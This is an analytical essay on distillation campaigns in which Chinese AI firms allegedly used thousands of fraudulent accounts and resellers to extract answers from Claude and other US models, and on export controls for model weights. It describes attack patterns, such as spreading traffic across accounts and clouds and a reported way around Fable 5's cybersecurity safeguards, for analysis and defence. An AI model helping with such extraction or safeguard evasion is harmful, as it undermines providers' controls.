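Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it is highly confident in this attribution, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

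| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that connected the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

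Anthropic identified the companies by how the accounts behaved and who seemed to be operating them, not from an ownership register. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected millions of answers by then.

Anthropic described the types of evidence it used but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or calculate an error rate. Request data that lead to a named researcher are probably stronger evidence than timing that fits a product launch, since rival companies often launch similar products within the same few months.

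Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the people behind fraudulent accounts had exploited most often. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a later and larger campaign that obtained more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

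That period lasted 45 days, so the average use per account was modest:

28,800,000 ÷ (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges a day

A programmer could easily send 26 requests in a morning. Some accounts must have been busier, and Anthropic may have closed others early, but with an average this low, a limit on each account does little. The campaign becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts, which together produced about 640,000 exchanges a day.

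A distiller may not need millions of answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose authors selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated them to make 10,750 training examples and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Suppose that better detection had blocked 90 per cent of the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek:

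150,000 × 0.10 = 15,000

The remainder would still be three times the number of answers in the Shanghai project. That project was a limited academic exercise, and distillation cannot reproduce everything a frontier model can do. But closing an account is less effective against a distiller than against an ordinary customer, because the distiller keeps the answers and can train on them repeatedly.

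### The September advisory

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale": Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

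The advisory extends the accusation to four American developers and lists the models that each Chinese company allegedly used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot's list has 18 entries, including Fable 5. But the advisory relies partly on the providers' own accounts. It cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and repeats a detail from Anthropic's February report, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

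The agencies connect DeepSeek's campaign with its V3 and R1 models and call the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The omitted data could include answers from older GPT models, but not from Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or Grok 4. Those three are on DeepSeek's list, but they came out after the original V3 and R1, so their answers could have helped only later versions.

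The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state organised the work. If Beijing merely tolerates the practice, a company might give it up once controls make it too expensive, whereas a state programme could continue at a loss.

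### What China says, and how much distillation matters

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day as groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

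The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says the same in its February report. But the accusation also concerns false accounts and broken terms of service, and defending distillation in general does not rebut those charges. Using a Chinese model whose licence allows distillation is also different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, according to Reuters, and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. Breach of contract may be easier to show than theft, because Anthropic's terms give customers who comply with them ownership of the answers they receive but forbid them to train competing models on those answers.

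Reuters also provides evidence that does not depend on the American companies. Its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

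These documents are strong evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. They are weaker evidence of how the developers got access, because naming GPT-4o as the source does not show whose account was used.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The dispute can't be resolved by counting exchanges. Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the extracted answers and one without, would be a better test, but only the developers have the data to do this.

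### Three ways into a model

Ownership checks have very different prospects depending on how a barred company gets access.

| Way in | Whom the provider sees | What an ownership check can do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A re-formed company with its own contract | A real company outside China | Stop it, if the check finds who controls the company | Source of payments, administrators, place of use |
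| A reseller | The reseller, but not its customers | Identify the reseller's owner only | A duty to name end users; monitoring of traffic |
| False accounts | Many apparently unrelated customers | Almost nothing | Identity checks; links between accounts |

Anthropic designed its rule for the re-formed company. Such a company wants a stable contract, pays its bills and would lose a lot if its account closed, so it has reasons to answer questions. The checks can still fail in the ways the bank experiments showed, and the company may be hard to classify. Manus, for instance, used Claude while most of its team worked in China, and later moved openly to Singapore.

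A reselling business owned entirely by a Singaporean passes every ownership test, even if all of its customers are in China. Anthropic bans resale without its approval but allows customers to build Claude into their own products, and the difference between the two can be small. A writing assistant that adds a few instructions and forwards each question to Claude is formally a product, but it gives users nearly the same thing as a resold account.

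When customers use Anthropic's models through a cloud platform, the cloud company usually opens the account and takes the payment, so it sees much of the evidence Anthropic would need to apply its ownership rule. Anthropic reports that reseller networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' clouds. Each company may then see only a part of the traffic that looks harmless.

Anthropic says that one such network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. This mixing also makes the counts harder to interpret. If a network serves a Chinese AI lab, a student in Shanghai and a shop in Hangzhou, someone has to decide which exchanges belong to the lab, and an error would change the lab's total even if every account was fraudulent.

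The advisory describes a grey market in which resellers charge a fraction of the official price. They might do this by obtaining accounts fraudulently, sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many users, or passing off a cheaper model as an expensive one. Researchers could test the last possibility by buying access from a random sample of resellers and comparing the models' answers with those from the official API. If 30 of 100 resellers supplied a weaker model, the market would provide less access to frontier models than its sales suggest. The provider can't detect this from its own records, because those requests never reach it.

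False accounts leave no company to investigate, so checks on real people matter more than checks on owners. Suppose every account needed a different person with a genuine passport, and each person charged 20 dollars. For 25,000 accounts, the cost would be:

25,000 × 20 = 500,000 dollars

That is less than two cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges, which a large company could easily pay. Recruiting 25,000 people would be a greater obstacle than the money, since it takes time and any of them might talk. Identity checks could therefore slow such a campaign despite the low price, but only if Anthropic applied them to nearly every account rather than just to a few uses.

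All the exchanges Anthropic counted in its two accusations came through fraudulent accounts, but this does not show that the ownership rule failed. A count of fraudulent accounts would omit Chinese-controlled companies that had genuine contracts and those that Anthropic had turned away. The rule may also have pushed some companies from open contracts to resellers, much as intermediaries took a larger share of the remaining trade after Western brands left Russia. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how many customers Anthropic refused or removed because of their owners, and how many of those came back under another name.

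### Worse answers for suspected distillers

The September advisory recommends that providers look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, compare the timing of requests across accounts, and share information with cloud companies and rivals. These measures are suited to detecting resellers and false accounts, which ownership checks mostly miss.

The agencies also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for instance by reducing the depth of the reasoning. A distiller opens another account when Anthropic closes its first one, but may train on worse answers for weeks if it doesn't know they have got worse.

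The Next Web objects that with every false alarm, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way to find out. The objection is serious because distillers are probably rare among customers, in which case even an accurate test flags mostly innocent ones. A company that tests models or processes thousands of similar documents could look much like a distiller. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can at least appeal, but a hospital or an engineering firm might rely on a degraded answer without knowing it.

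Providers could limit secret degradation to accounts for which they already have strong evidence of fraud. For a registered company with a contract, it would be fairer to ask for an explanation first and suspend the account if the answer is unconvincing.

### Excluded firms and users' privacy

Anthropic's rule excludes customers for what their owners might do, so it will exclude some that pose little risk. For example, a European carmaker with its offices, engineers and factories in Europe but a majority owner in Hangzhou could not use Claude even to answer customers' letters. A rival in which a Chinese company owns exactly 50 per cent would fall outside the rule's example of majority ownership. If the concern is that Beijing could demand data, the rule has some logic for both companies, but one extra share hardly changes the risk.

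Exceptions would reduce this cost. For example, Anthropic could accept a Chinese-owned carmaker as a customer for specific uses, with limits on volume and no access from China. Each exception would take staff time, so large customers would be more likely to get one than small firms.

Identity checks affect far more people than the ownership rule does. After Anthropic introduced them in 2026, TechRadar reported worries that the company might use the identity documents for other purposes, which Anthropic denies. Persona keeps the images on its own systems, but Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal.

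The monitoring could also expose people who don't work for a lab. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers from the data attached to their requests, and the same method could identify a Chinese journalist who uses a reseller to avoid censorship. The journalist also breaks the regional terms, and nothing in a network address distinguishes them from a lab's employee. Deleting the data on accounts that turn out not to be part of a coordinated campaign would limit the harm, while sharing it with other companies or the government would increase it.

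### Anthropic's interest in the accusation

Anthropic campaigns for stronger export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Its February report argues that these Chinese labs' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips. Both arguments make the controls look more effective than critics claim. Fortune (2026) questions where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and CyberScoop notes that writers, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies over their own training data.

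These interests justify asking for the underlying records, but they do not make the counts false. Other sources support parts of the account. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, though OpenAI is also a competitor. The Chinese papers that Reuters found provide support from the other side of the dispute. The ownership rule also turns away paying customers, which goes against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest.

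There is therefore strong evidence that the practice exists and fairly good evidence that the named companies took part. The public has to rely mainly on Anthropic for the exact totals, and Anthropic's claim about the effect on Chinese progress goes further than its published evidence.

An independent auditor could check the attributions without publishing customers' data. Anthropic would give the auditor records from a random sample of the accounts it attributed to each company, mixed with accounts it considered innocent, and the auditor would classify them without knowing how Anthropic had labeled them. If the auditor agreed with Anthropic in 95 of 100 cases, outsiders would have much better reason to trust the totals.

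### Open-weight models as a substitute

A company that cannot buy access to Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it without an account. Several of the companies named in the advisory publish such models. Exclusion does less harm to the carmaker in Europe as a result, because an open-weight model can answer customers' letters well enough. Under the ownership rule, a barred company loses only the advantage that the best American models have over the best model it can download.

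That difference matters most to a rival developer. If it wants to train on better answers than its own model can give, a weaker open-weight model will not provide them, so it still has a reason to pay resellers. If it succeeds and publishes its new model's weights, other barred companies can benefit from the extracted answers without opening an account with an American provider.

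## Model weights: what a control can do before and after a copy leaves

A barred company can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it needs someone to send it a copy of the weights to run a closed one. With that copy, the company would have all of the model's capabilities, and the provider would have no account to close. The company could also remove safeguards more easily than an API customer could.

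Sending a copy takes very little time. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each one in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, it would take:

(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

No customs office records the transfer, and because the sender keeps the original, an inspector would find nothing missing from the developer's files. Running the copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. If the company reduces each weight to one byte, the model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold it. That is about 2 per cent of the 757 H100s that a tenant can rent without exceeding the BIS threshold. Serving millions of users would take many more.

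An ownership check therefore has to work before the copy leaves. If the developer learns a week later that its Singapore customer belongs to a barred company, the developer can cancel the contract and sue, but it cannot make sure that no copy remains.

### What classification 4E091 covered

The only general US export control written for model weights was classification 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training operations as a proxy for capability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would take about 290 days to reach the threshold, and 757 of them would take more than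 ten years.

The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since there was no reason to divert a model when a better one could be downloaded. If matching the best open-weight model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was well over the original threshold. A Chinese developer could therefore have freed American closed models from the control by publishing a more capable one.

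Sending covered weights to any country required a licence, but BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in 19 places, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely, and could keep them in most other countries, though not in China or the other places under a US arms embargo. If a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the 19, BIS would refuse a licence by default.

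This rule was much harder to escape by moving than the headquarters test for chips, which restricts only the countries it names. Lantern, the hypothetical AI developer with founders from China, might pass the chip test by moving its managers from Beijing to Singapore, but that move would not have helped it get weights because Singapore was not among the 19. The rule also applied the same presumption of refusal to honest companies in India, Poland and Israel.

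The control also covered weights trained outside the United States if the training used chips subject to US export rules. BIS argued that nobody could train such a large model without advanced chips. A French developer that wanted to license its closed model to an Indian bank would therefore have needed permission from BIS, which would probably have refused. But if the developer had sent the weights without asking, BIS would have had no shipping record to alert it.

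Cloud providers received a separate warning, Red Flag 28. When a provider helped a customer from outside the 19 places train a covered model, BIS expected the provider to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

The customer could lie about who owns it, but the provider has months to check before any copy of the weights leaves. A job that occupies 10,000 chips for most of a year is hard to overlook, and the finished weights are still on the provider's machines when the job ends. A company selling chips to a new trader seldom has that much time.

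### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters went back to the earlier rules (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), which had no classification for weights.

4E091 stayed in the regulations, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule for review that was expected to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. BIS wrote then that the AI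 Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so nobody can say how well the control on weights would have worked.

### The law that still applies

Closed American weights are probably now EAR99, the category for items that US export regulations cover but do not list. Most exports of these items need no licence, but some do, depending on who receives the item, where it goes and how it will be used.

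A developer still needs a licence to send weights to most companies on the Entity List. It can send them without one to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, at least until the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends, if it has no reason to think the subsidiary will pass them on. It also needs a licence if it knows the recipient will use them for weapons of mass destruction or for Chinese military intelligence. Like the remote-access rule, these catch-all controls depend on what the seller knows. BIS emphasised them in May 2025 for chips used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

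The rules on foreign staff now have less effect than they might have had under 4E091. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in California counts as an export to that employee's country. 4E091 exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the 19 places, or with a parent there. Now that BIS has removed 4E091, a developer ordinarily needs no licence to share weights with any of its foreign engineers, though it may still need one to share advanced chip designs.

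The government can also write to one company about one model. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the directive of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for every user because it could not check nationalities in real time. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem.

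About two weeks later, a second letter exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement on Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press quotes the letter in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Applying such an order to API customers conflicts with BIS's older view that using software remotely is not an export. Applying it to a copy of the weights sent abroad would have a stronger legal basis. Orders like this could replace part of 4E091, but officials have to know about the model and act before the developer sends a copy.

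### Four ways for weights to leave

Suppose a California developer has a closed model that exceeds the 4E091 threshold and is better than any open-weight model. Suppose also that nobody involved is on the Entity List and that the developer knows of no forbidden use. The table compares present law with the old control as it would have applied had BIS enforced it.

| Case | Under 4E091 | Since 19 November 2026 |
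|---|---|---|
| The developer sends weights to its own subsidiary in Singapore | No licence if the subsidiary stores them securely | No licence |
| A Singapore group buys the developer | Licence needed before the new parent receives a copy; refusal presumed | No export licence, though the government can review the takeover |
| The developer hosts weights in a Malaysian data centre | No licence if the site meets the security standards | No licence and no export rule on storage |
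| The developer moves its headquarters to Singapore | Licence needed for new copies sent there; refusal presumed | No licence |

Suppose instead that the developer in the first case wants to license its weights to another company's subsidiary, such as the German subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. 4E091 required a licence for this because of the parent, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Today the subsidiary ordinarily doesn't need a licence to receive the weights, even for a model trained on thousands of H100s, though it still needs one to buy a single H100.

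When a company is sold, its model weights can stay on the same server in California, so the sale itself is not an export. Under 4E091, the new parent would have needed a licence before anyone sent it a copy. The law now relies mainly on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and can recommend that the president block one. Some buyers must notify the committee in advance if the target makes technology that would need an export licence, but closed weights no longer trigger that duty by themselves. The committee has no jurisdiction if the company that holds the weights has no American business.

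Copying weights from California to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, is an export under the long-standing BIS view described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, even if customers there only use the model through an API. 4E091 allowed this on condition that the site was secure. That was probably its most useful requirement, because licensing alone does not stop theft. Without it, security depends on the developer's own precautions. Confidential computing can keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, so that the operator cannot simply copy them. Checking who owns the data centre is still worthwhile, but the developer has to do it before the first upload.

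4E091 had a gap when a developer moved its headquarters. While still in California, the developer could have sent the weights to its Singapore subsidiary under the exception. If it moved its headquarters there six months later, it would no longer have qualified for new copies, but the exception did not clearly require it to delete or return the copy it already had. Under present law, the developer can move the weights and its headquarters in either order.

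A developer that had moved could also train its next model in Singapore. Classification 4E091 would have covered that model if the training used American-controlled chips, so sending the weights to engineers in Beijing would have required a licence. Now that the classification is gone, US law no longer covers a foreign-trained model merely because it was trained on those chips. It can still restrict the chips themselves if the developer's true headquarters is in China.

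### No known case so far

There is no public case of closed frontier weights leaving through a re-formed company, so these four cases are hypothetical. When BIS introduced the control, its evidence of diversion was that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips. BIS argued that the risk was greater for weights because anyone who stole them could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. This is right about how easily weights can be moved, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

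The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a secret copy leaves few traces. But cases are also likely to be rare, because developers of closed models seldom give customers the weights, and a barred company can use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without them.

### Whether to bring a control back

BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Several American technology companies complained that the rule hampered their business without making the country safer, although other AI companies supported it, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Much of this criticism was about limits on how many chips each country could buy. The criticism is weaker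 against the control on weights, which applied to a handful of developers with few reasons to send their weights to anyone.

A better argument for removing the control is that it might soon have had little left to protect. Khawam points out that export controls cannot recall published weights, and 4E091 covered only closed models that were ahead of the published ones. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, the control protects each closed model for about six months. Six months of protection may still be valuable if the model can find security flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

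Controls on weights also face a constitutional objection. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In American law these usually mean clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court. They would matter most to a developer that wants to publish its weights, because a private transfer to one foreign customer looks much more like an ordinary export.

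The case for restoring a control is that a single mistake can be permanent. Jenner & Block judges that the concerns behind the old rule remain. The United States now restricts the chips used to train a model more tightly than the finished model. A developer normally has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights, so the law adds least while the same people own the company and most when a new owner or headquarters could change that interest.

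A new control could therefore be much narrower than 4E091. It could require a developer with covered weights to get approval before it changes its ultimate parent, moves its headquarters or gives another company a copy, and to meet security standards wherever it stores the weights. Before a deal closed, officials would need to know who controlled the buyer and where every copy was, because the new owner's engineers could take a copy on their first day.
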